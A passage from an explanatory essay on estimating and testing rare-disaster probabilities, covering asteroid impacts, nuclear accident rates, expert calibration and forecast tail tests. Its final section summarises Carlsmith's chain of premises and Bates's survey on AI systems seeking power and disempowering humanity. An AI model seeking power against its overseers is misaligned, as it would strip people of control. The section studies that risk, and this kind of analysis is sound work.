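where h is the height in kilometres and E the energy in megatons. If the asteroid reached the ground before exploding, h would be zero and the radius only 20 kilometres. The airburst damages more than twice the area.

| Part of the model | How the analysts set it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flight through the air | Equations for drag, gravity and loss of mass | Physics |
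| Speed and entry angle | Simulated orbits of near-Earth asteroids; angles near 45° are the most likely | Physics |
| Size | Brightness, combined with reflectivities from an infrared survey | Statistics on asteroids |
| Density | Meteorite densities, reduced for empty space inside asteroids, using data on 97 objects | Statistics on asteroids |
| People in the damaged area | Census figures on a grid | Statistics on people |
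| Strength at first breakup | 0.1 to 10 megapascals | Judgement, from published ranges |
| Share of energy that drives the blast | 100% | Judgement |
| Share of energy given off as heat | 0.03% to 3% | Judgement, from published ranges |
| Who counts as affected | Everyone inside the larger circle | Judgement |

These judgements strongly affect the estimated damage. At 20 kilometres per second, the weakest asteroids in the range start to break up about 60 kilometres above the ground and the strongest just below 30. Mathias and colleagues acknowledge that only part of the energy goes into the blast. However, a moving explosion has a stronger effect on the ground than the stationary nuclear tests used to derive the formula, and they chose 100% as a worst case. Assuming 50%, as an earlier assessment did, reduces the blast radius in the example to 23 kilometres and the damaged area by about 40%.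 The effect of heat is even less certain. With a middle value for heat's share of the energy, severe burns extend 7 kilometres from the point below the burst. The lowest value gives no severe burns on the ground, and the highest extends them to 37 kilometres, beyond the blast radius.

Only a few real events are available for comparison. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide burst over Chelyabinsk in Russia with an energy of roughly half a megaton. Mathias and colleagues report that their breakup model can reproduce the kind of flares observed there. This gives the breakup stage some support, although modellers can adjust the asteroid's strength to fit the event. The baseline model would have counted nobody as affected, yet the shock wave injured more than 1,000 people. Its blast formula gives no damage from a half-megaton burst higher than about 5 kilometres, and the Chelyabinsk asteroid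 burst roughly 30 kilometres up. Later versions add a zone of milder damage, where windows shatter, and count 10% of its residents as affected.

For the asteroid sizes Mathias and colleagues examined, up to 300 metres, the most likely number of people affected is zero, because most impacts happen over ocean or empty land. If the world's population were spread evenly over the globe, the average number of people affected would be the same, but the worst outcomes would affect about a tenth as many people.

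### An exercise with an invented asteroid

The organizers of a planetary defence conference in May 2025 invented an asteroid that might hit Earth in April 2041. In *Impact Risk Assessment*, Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2025) estimated the harm with a newer version of the model, which adds tsunamis and effects on the global climate. The model counts 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of residents as affected, depending on how severe the damage is where they live. In the exercise, a spacecraft later flew past the asteroid and measured it.

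| | First assessment (August 2024) | After the flyby (April 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of impact | 1.6% | 100% |
| Diameter | 50 to 280 m | 140 to 160 m |
| Energy, 5th to 95th percentile | 10 to 200 megatons | 58 to 124 megatons |
| Possible location | A corridor from the South Pacific across Africa to the Barents Sea | Angola or the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| Chance of affecting more than 10,000 people, given impact | 26% | About 100% |
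| More than 100,000, given impact | 10% | 96% |
| More than 1 million, given impact | 1% | 1.3% |
| Average number affected, given impact | 52,000 | 490,000 |

Multiplying the first assessment's results by the probability of impact gives an overall 0.16% chance of affecting more than 100,000 people and an overall average of about 830 people affected. Even if the asteroid hit, there was a 49% chance that it would affect nobody. Tsunamis contributed little, reaching populated coasts in fewer than 0.5% of simulated impacts.

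After the flyby, the overall average was almost 600 times as high as before. Knowing that the asteroid would hit accounts for a factor of about 60. Ruling out an ocean impact roughly doubled the average, and the rest of the increase came from the number of people living in the target area and a larger expected blast. The size measurement narrowed the range of energies from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, but the asteroid's density and strength remained as uncertain as before because a flyby could not measure them.

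Measuring only the asteroid's size would have helped much less. In the exercise for the 2027 conference, Wheeler, Coates and colleagues (2027), in *Impact Risk Assessment*, start from a diameter of 82 metres, which the James Webb Space Telescope measured to within about 2.5 metres. The probability of impact is 19%, and the possible impact locations stretch from the North Pacific to Turkey. If the asteroid hits, it could affect anywhere from zero to 3 million people, with a 50% chance of affecting none.

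Size matters more when astronomers decide which asteroids to search for. Mathias and colleagues calculated the diameter below which asteroids together have a one in a million chance per year of affecting at least 10,000 people. With known diameters, this threshold was 65 metres. They then sorted the same simulated impacts by the diameter an astronomer would infer from brightness, assuming average reflectivity. The threshold fell below 20 metres, because some large, dark asteroids look small.

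### The course of 2024 YR4

The same questions had arisen with a real asteroid a few months before the 2025 conference. A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, after it had passed Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs how the estimated probability of an impact on 22 December 2032 changed. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) includes the updates from the days around that probability's peak.

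| Date | Probability of impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | |
| 27 January | Just over 1% | Three independent centres agree that it has passed 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% | Formal notice to the United Nations, the first outside an exercise |
| About 6 February | 1.9% | |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 19 February | 1.5% | |
| 20 February | 0.28% | |
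| 24 February | 0.004% | All-clear |

Most of these figures come from NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS). The other two centres, both European, estimated 2.8% and 2.3% at the peak. In late January, one of them estimated 0.99% while CNEOS estimated 0.5%, partly because the teams evaluate the measurements differently. The peak depended on just two new positions, from two telescopes, after a week when the full moon made observation difficult.

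The estimated impact probability for Apophis, a much larger asteroid, had changed in a similar way in 2004. According to *NEOviz* (2024), the probability of an impact in 2029 rose from 0.02% to a peak of 2.7% on 27 December.

### Why the probability rises before it collapses

Astronomers can predict an asteroid's position years ahead only to within a narrow strip of space. New observations shorten the strip. As long as Earth lies in the strip, it takes up a larger share as the strip shrinks, so the probability of impact rises. Once the strip no longer reaches Earth, the probability drops to almost zero. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) gave this explanation for the rise on the day the probability peaked.

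Suppose Earth is a target 16,000 kilometres wide, which is wider than the planet itself because gravity pulls in near misses. The asteroid will really pass 300,000 kilometres away. (*2024 YR4* (2026), a search of old telescope images, puts the real miss distance at about 330,000 kilometres, give or take 70,000.) If the predicted position follows a bell curve centred on the true one, the probability of impact is approximately

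P = 16,000 ÷ (σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted position and d the distance by which the asteroid will miss, both in kilometres. The first factor grows as σ shrinks. The second becomes tiny once σ is much smaller than d. For an asteroid that will hit the centre of the target, d is zero and the second factor is always 1.

| Standard deviation of the predicted position | Probability if the asteroid will miss | Probability if it will hit |
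|---|---|---|
| 10 million km | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 3 million km | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 1 million km | 0.61% | 0.64% |
| 300,000 km | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 150,000 km | 0.58% | 4.3% |
| 100,000 km | 0.07% | 6.4% |
| 75,000 km | 0.003% | 8.5% |
| 5,000 km | 0% | 89% |

The two columns are almost the same until the standard deviation falls below a million kilometres. Until then, astronomers cannot tell a hit from a near miss, and both probabilities rise. The probability for the miss peaks when the standard deviation equals the miss distance. In practice, the centre of the strip also moves with each new measurement, so the probabilities change less smoothly.

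Such a rise would be evidence of error only if it happened too often. If 10,000 asteroids each have a correctly estimated impact probability of 0.05%, about five of them will hit Earth. If 3.1% is also a correct estimate for those that reach it, about 3.1% of those will hit. No more than about 160 of the 10,000, or one in 62, can therefore reach 3.1%, because more would imply more than five hits. Smaller rises can be much more common, and the probability could double for up to half of the asteroids. The rise for 2024 YR4 was therefore unusual for any one asteroid, but less surprising given how many asteroids astronomers track. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) reports that monitoring systems were already finding hundreds of new asteroids with possible impacts every year, and that the impact probabilities often rose before falling to zero.

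Davide Farnocchia of CNEOS predicted the rise by simulating future observations. Around 12 January he gave a 70% chance that the impact probability would pass 1%, probably in late February or early March. It passed 1% sooner, on 27 January. But the 70% looks too high. By the same reasoning, an estimate can have a 70% chance of reaching 1% only if it is already at least 0.7%, and CNEOS's estimate was 0.55% on 21 January.

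The Moon stayed in the strip after Earth had left it, and the probability of a lunar impact followed the same pattern. It rose from 0.8% in mid-February 2025 to 1.7% when Earth was given the all-clear and 4.3% in June. The Associated Press's *No chance asteroid will slam into the moon in 2032, NASA says* (2026) reports that it fell to zero after new Webb observations in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) gives a miss distance of 22,900 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 800 kilometres.

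The first estimate of impact probability may be unsound because, with very few observations, it can depend mainly on the analyst's assumptions about which orbits are likely. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) examines 2008 TC3, a small asteroid that hit Earth. Four observations over 43 minutes gave an impact probability of 63% under one assumption and 2.4% under another. With seven observations over 99 minutes, the probability was at least 96% under every assumption tested.

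### Many asteroids, not one

The miss by 2024 YR4 is almost no evidence for or against the 3.1% estimate, because a correct estimate of 3.1% is followed by a miss 97% of the time. A calibration test needs many tracked asteroids. Analysts would record each one's impact probability at the same point, such as a week after discovery, and compare the average with the share that eventually hit. Grouping the asteroids by peak probability would not work, because the estimate for an asteroid that hits keeps rising towards 100%, so every asteroid that peaked at 3% missed.

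If 100 asteroids were each correctly estimated to have a 3% chance of hitting Earth, about three should hit, and the chance of no hits would be about 5%. But Borzych counts only two asteroids in 25 years that reached level 3 on the Torino scale, the alert level for a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Simulations can provide more cases. In *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014), about 30% of the simulated asteroids that passed close to Earth had an impact probability above one in a million at some time, and none exceeded 3%. Such a study can check the calculations, but only under the measurement errors its designers assumed.

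Astronomers should soon have more real data. Borzych reports that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope could find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys. Each later observation of an asteroid shows whether it is where its earlier orbit estimate placed it, so astronomers can test the orbit stage without waiting for an impact. But asteroids that miss Earth can't be used to test the breakup, blast or casualty stages.

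## How estimates of rare harms are tested

The simplest way to test an estimated accident rate is to wait and count the accidents. If they happen at random at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T years without an accident, the analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence only that

λ < 3/T

Supporting a claimed accident rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year takes about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The world's roughly 400 reactors would need 750 years to accumulate that many, and the reactors would not stay the same for that long.

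### How long a wrong claim can survive

Suppose an operator claims an accident rate of 10⁻⁵ when the true rate is five times as high. The analyst rejects the claim if the chance of at least as many accidents as occurred would be 5% or less at the claimed rate.

| Reactor-years | Accidents expected if the claim is right | Accidents expected at the true rate | Accidents needed to reject the claim | Chance of rejecting it |
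|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 2 | 17% |
| 35,000 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 2 | 52% |
| 80,000 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 76% |
| 134,000 | 1.34 | 6.7 | 4 | 90% |

The world's reactors have run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so the error would probably still be undetected. A fleet of 400 reactors would have to run for 200 years in total to give a 76% chance of detecting it, and about four accidents would happen in that time.

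Larger errors can be detected sooner. A single accident in the first 5,000 reactor-years is enough to reject a claim of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The worldwide record contains three accidents if Fukushima counts as one. The chance of three or more is about 1 in 2,000 at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and 19% at 10⁻⁴. If each Fukushima reactor counts separately, there were five accidents, and the chance of five or more at 10⁻⁴ is 2%.

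Siu and colleagues show how uncertain an estimated rate is when there are few events. From one core damage accident in 3,840 American reactor-years, they estimate a rate between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁴ (5th to 95th percentile), a factor of 80. For six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years worldwide, the range is 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁴.

When no events have occurred, prior assumptions can affect an estimate more than the record does. American reactors have had no large early releases in those 3,840 reactor-years, so the 3/T bound is 8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues' 95th percentile is eight times lower, because they combined the record with a prior distribution that favoured low rates.

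### Learning from near misses

Engineers can learn more from the same years of operation by also counting events that could have become accidents. In reactor safety, these events are called precursors, and each would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. For example, the 2011 tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres from the plant that melted down. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and the operators kept the reactors under control.

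For each precursor, analysts estimate the conditional probability p that it would have led to core damage. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, add up these probabilities:

core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ reactor-years

Suppose a fleet has had no accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, but has had ten precursors that each had a 0.1% chance of leading to an accident and one that had a 1% chance. These probabilities sum to 0.02, so the estimated rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per reactor-year. Counting accidents alone would give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻³, which is 150 times as high. Half of the estimate comes from the one serious precursor, so it is less reliable than eleven events might suggest.

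Wheatley and colleagues applied the method to four groups of countries. The rates below are in units of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with the 10th to 90th percentile range in brackets.

| Region | Reactor-years | Rate from other precursors | Added by the major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full history | 4,300 | 2.5 (1.4 to 3.6) | 2.3, Three Mile Island |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | None |
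| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.5) | None |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.1) | 12.1, Fukushima, including the near misses at Daini |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 4.8 (3.0 to 6.1) | 4.3, Chernobyl |

The American figures rely on the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which has published conditional probabilities for hundreds of events, calculated with models of the individual plants. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC estimated a core damage frequency of 2.3 × 10⁻³ for 1969 to 1979. The table implies nearly the same figure before 1980, about 2.2 × 10⁻³, more than half of which comes from Three Mile Island. Without that accident, the early rate would still be about 17 times the later one, so the evidence that American reactors became safer does not depend on it.

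Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the precursors support current estimates of less than 10⁻⁴ for American plants, and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵. The support for 10⁻⁵ is weaker because the American average from 1980 onward is 6 × 10⁻⁵.

The test is also only partly independent of the models it checks. Operating experience shows how often precursors occur, but the probability that one would have led to core damage comes from a risk model. If the model underestimates how likely the remaining steps are, the precursor estimate will be too low as well. Accidents that did happen can make the estimate too high. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1, although the stuck relief valve might have closed. Wheatley and colleagues point out that this overcounts the risk.

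Outside the United States, the probabilities are much rougher. The researchers inferred them from scores on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues explain in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (2018) that a near miss can score no more than 3, however close it came to disaster. By the scale's logic, an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident should score 6. The scores are therefore least informative about the differences between the most dangerous precursors, which matter most to the sum.

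The database contains about 900 events, but reporting varies between countries. North America has 55% of the events relevant to core safety but only 29% of the reactor-years, at least partly because its regulators publish more. Where operators or regulators don't disclose near misses, the estimated accident rate will be too low.

Precursors can also reveal scenarios that the models omit. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its risk models did not capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. If the missing precursors were as dangerous on average as the rest, a model without them would understate the risk by a factor of about 1.4. The factor could be much larger if a few of the missing precursors were especially dangerous, and it does not account for accidents that start without an earlier near miss.

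### Testing one stage at a time

Some stages in the chain from exposure to harm happen often enough to test directly. Failures of reactor components are one example. Siu and colleagues consider the components approximately exchangeable, even though whole reactors are not. Testing a single stage can take far fewer observations than testing the whole chain, but the reduction depends on where in the chain the stage lies.

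In the invented example of lorries pumping a toxic liquid, suppose the true probability is 1% at each of three stages: a transfer leaks, the valve then fails to close, and vapour then crosses the fence. Estimating a probability to within about 10% requires around 100 failures. Inspectors watching ordinary operations would see about 100 leaks in 10,000 transfers. The valve has to close only after a leak, so seeing 100 valve failures would take about a million transfers. Seeing vapour cross the fence 100 times would take about 100 million transfers, as many as estimating the accident probability by counting accidents.

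Engineers avoid this by creating the earlier failures on purpose. They can release liquid on a test rig 10,000 times and record how often the valve fails. The measured failure rate gives the right conditional probability only if the rig reproduces the conditions of a real leak, including the corrosive liquid and the age of the valve.

Small errors can also pass the test at every stage and still multiply into a large one. Suppose the analyst estimates the probability of failure at each of the three stages as 1% when it is really 1.5%, and tests each stage 1,000 times. The analyst expects ten failures per stage and gets about 15. If the estimate were right, 15 or more failures would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the usual 5% test does not reject it. All three estimates could pass in this way while their product was too low by a factor of 3.4.

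### Scoring the experts

For many stages the only source is expert judgement, and analysts can test the experts too. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method for this in 1988, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*.

Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, one true answer in ten should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With ten questions, such an expert has a 7% chance of three or more true answers outside the range, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more.

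Cooke's calibration score also takes account of which side the answers fall on. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fall in them, p₁ to p₄ the expected shares, and n the number of questions, the analyst calculates

D = 2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a D at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An expert with two answers below the range, two above it and three in each middle interval scores about 0.10. If all four of the outside answers are above the range, the score drops to about 0.008, because the expert's estimates are then too low as well as too narrow. (With only ten questions,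 the chi-squared distribution is a rough approximation.)

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. The analyst weights each expert's answers by the product of a calibration score, which measures accuracy, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by several powers of ten, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff get no weight.

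One study asked nine specialists about the damage done by invasive species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes. Its 13 calibration questions asked about quantities such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which official reports later published. The specialists' scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. An equally weighted average of all nine scored 0.044, while a weighted combination that used only two of them scored 0.93. This comparison favours the weighted combination because its weights were set using the same 13 questions.

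Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions. About three quarters of the experts failed at the 5% level, though only about 5% should fail if all were accurate.

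Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for different splits. The weighted combination had a better overall score than the equal average in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, because mean accuracy was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for the equal average. In a study with ten questions, each test used only two, so it could hardly detect poor accuracy. The results are good evidence that weighting makes expert ranges more informative, but they do not show that it improves estimates of the tails.

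The researchers also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study, and recalculated the scores. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if luck explained the differences.

The result also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging their percentiles produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions, as the NRC did for its reactor panels, keeps both ranges.

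The method is seriously limited for rare disasters because calibration questions seldom concern events that rare. Ten questions can show whether an expert's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they are almost no test of a claimed 1 in 1,000 chance. Suppose an expert sets upper limits and says each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, when the true chance is 1 in 100. All ten answers would still fall below those limits 90% of the time, compared with 99% for an accurate expert. It would take about 3,000 questions to find three answers above an accurate expert's limits, five times as many as in all 49 studies together.

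The questions used to test experts also need to resemble the ones they will be asked to estimate. Colson and Cooke report that how well experts answer almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, does not predict how well they answer questions in their own field. They note that when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, there may be no experts who can predict it.

### Checking a whole distribution

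Forecasters who issue many probability distributions can check them without choosing particular percentiles. If tomorrow's rainfall is at the 70th percentile of the distribution forecast for it, its probability integral transform, or PIT, is 0.70. In general, the PIT is F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near both ends mean the distributions are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide.

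This check is poor at detecting errors in the probabilities of rare events. Out of 1,000 forecasts, ten outcomes should fall above the 99th percentile. If 20 do, the forecasts understate the risk by half, but on a chart with ten bars, the last bar rises only from 100 to 110, a difference that chance often produces. Checking the coverage of a single interval can reveal even less. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that a 95% interval can have exactly the right coverage while the forecast assigns badly wrong probabilities to tail events. For example, all the misses may be on the high side, so that the upper tail contains 5% of outcomes when the forecast gave it 2.5%.

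Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, developed a test for the tail that asks about frequency and severity separately. The analyst chooses a high threshold t, such as 10 millimetres of rain in a day. For frequency, the test uses the

occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

A ratio of 2 means that extreme events happen twice as often as forecast. For severity, the analyst takes only the outcomes above t and calculates

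excess PIT = (F(y) − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t))

If a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 10 millimetres and a 1% chance of more than 15, and 15 millimetres falls, the excess PIT is (0.99 − 0.90) ÷ 0.10, or 0.9. These values should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The analyst needs both checks because a forecaster who gives half the correct probability to every amount above the threshold passes the severity check but has an occurrence ratio of 2.

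Allen and colleagues applied the test to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather model, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. Both looked reliable in the usual checks, but the logistic forecasts gave far too little probability to heavy rain.

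Allen and colleagues judge the other correction to be calibrated in the tail, although its results were mixed. At 15 millimetres, it passed the severity test (p = 0.83) but narrowly failed the frequency test at the 5% level (p = 0.04). At 5 and 10 millimetres, it failed the severity test but passed the frequency test. These tests treat every forecast as independent, but nearby stations often share a storm, so the evidence against the forecasts is probably weaker than the p-values suggest.

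Estimates can also pass a test on average because their errors cancel. In a fleet of reactors, the estimates could add up to the observed number of accidents even if they were too low for half the plants and too high for the rest. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping forecasts by the information available beforehand and repeating the test within each group, though each group then contains fewer extreme events.

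Other researchers have begun to use and extend the test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) applies the occurrence ratio to forecasts of record-breaking heat. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail errors when training forecasting models. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) proposes a check that depends on each case's features, so it can flag forecasts as unreliable in some situations but not others.

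All these methods need enough extreme outcomes. The highest rainfall threshold was near the 99.5th percentile, so roughly 400 outcomes exceeded it. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) sets its thresholds so that each tail contains enough outcomes to evaluate. For an event expected once in a million cases, an analyst would have to assume that the pattern among moderate extremes also holds for far more extreme outcomes.

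### Scoring rules and the forecaster's dilemma

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, so that analysts can rank competing forecasters. A rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

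Proper scoring rules can penalize errors about rare events very little. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 has an expected Brier score less than 0.1% worse than one who is correct. The same error raises the expected logarithmic penalty by about 18%, but analysts still need enough events to tell that difference from chance.

The problem is more general for distributions. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They show that using several rules together does not solve this. In the rainfall study, the logistic forecasts scored about 1% better overall than those with the more reliable tail.

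Judging forecasters only on the disasters that occurred rewards exaggeration. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes that had a predictable part and a random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it correctly. Another, the "extremist", also knew it but always added 2.5 to the forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, largest 5% of outcomes |
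|---|---|---|
| Makes the best possible forecast | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Ignores the predictable part and always forecasts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes are large partly because of unpredictable bad luck, so even the best forecasts are too low for them on average. Someone who always predicts calamity will therefore look good if forecasts are checked only after calamities. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that merely sorting forecasts by what happened afterwards biases the evaluation.

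This can have serious consequences for forecasters. Lerch and colleagues describe the case of six Italian scientists after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning and sentenced them to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, or using proper scoring rules that give extra weight to a region chosen in advance. The tail test also looks at outcomes above a threshold, but it compares them with the forecast distribution given that the threshold was passed. Its occurrence ratio includes the forecasts for every uneventful day, so a forecaster who regularly overstates the chance of an extreme event gets a ratio well below 1. For the Shuttle, the equivalent is to judge each estimate on all 135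 flights, not just the two that ended in disaster.

### What the tests leave unchecked

None of these tests can show that a model includes every way an accident could happen. The risk model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating events, from pipe breaks to a solar storm, and contains 4,260 fault trees. Wheatley and colleagues stress that even for a model of this kind, nobody can prove that the list of accident sequences is complete. Accident counts and precursors can reveal an omitted cause, but only after it has led to an accident or a near miss.

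| Test | What it can reject | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Counting disasters | A claimed rate that is far too low, once a few disasters have happened | Rates below about 3/T; **causes that have not yet struck**; changes in the system |
| Precursor analysis | A rate that does not fit the near misses; a model that lacks a scenario seen in practice | The remaining steps to disaster; unreported near misses; **causes that give no warning** |
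| Tests of single stages | A wrong probability for a stage that occurs often or that engineers can reproduce | Dependence between stages; unrealistic test conditions; **missing stages and scenarios** |
| Cooke's method | Experts whose ranges are too narrow, too wide or off-centre | Judgements about events much rarer than 1 in 20; **questions nobody thought to ask** |
| PIT for whole distributions | Forecasts that are generally too narrow, too wide or biased | The far tail; errors that cancel; **causes absent from the record** |
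| Tail calibration | Wrong frequency or severity of outcomes above a threshold | Outcomes far beyond the threshold; **causes absent from the record** |
| Proper scoring rules | The worse of two forecasts, given enough cases | Whether the better one is good enough; wrong tails; **causes absent from the record** |

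## Loss of control over AI: multiplying conditional probabilities

No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so nobody can estimate the chance by counting cases. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the path into six premises, much as a reactor analyst splits the path to a meltdown. Each premise has a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and the scenario requires all six to come true by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help them.

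Reviewers of the report published their own numbers, and nine of them gave a probability for every premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 25% to 90% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% to 80% |
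| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 90% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5% to 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 50% to 98% |

Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise, such as a developer who releases a dangerous system by accident.

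In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without changing the published probabilities for the premises. Small increases in those probabilities are enough to double the overall estimate. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

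### Replacing the numbers with distributions

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argued that a single number for each premise hides too much of the uncertainty. He entered the essay in a contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Future Fund, the philanthropic fund that ran the contest, estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if someone builds AGI.

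Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as fully or marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's chain to the contest by assuming that AGI is invented and dropping the 2070 deadline. He also added a stage to exclude catastrophes in which people deliberately use AGI to do harm.

| Stage, given the ones before it | Average, all respondents | Average, experts |
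|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems, which do what people intend, are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
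| **Product of the averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Total when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage and multiplied the six answers to get one possible value for the risk. It did this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilizations when there seem to be so many places for them to arise.

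The headline result is a geometric mean of about 1.6%. (The geometric mean of 5,000 numbers is the 5,000th root of their product.) About 51% of the simulated risks were below 3%, so Bates concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. About 5% were 50% or higher.

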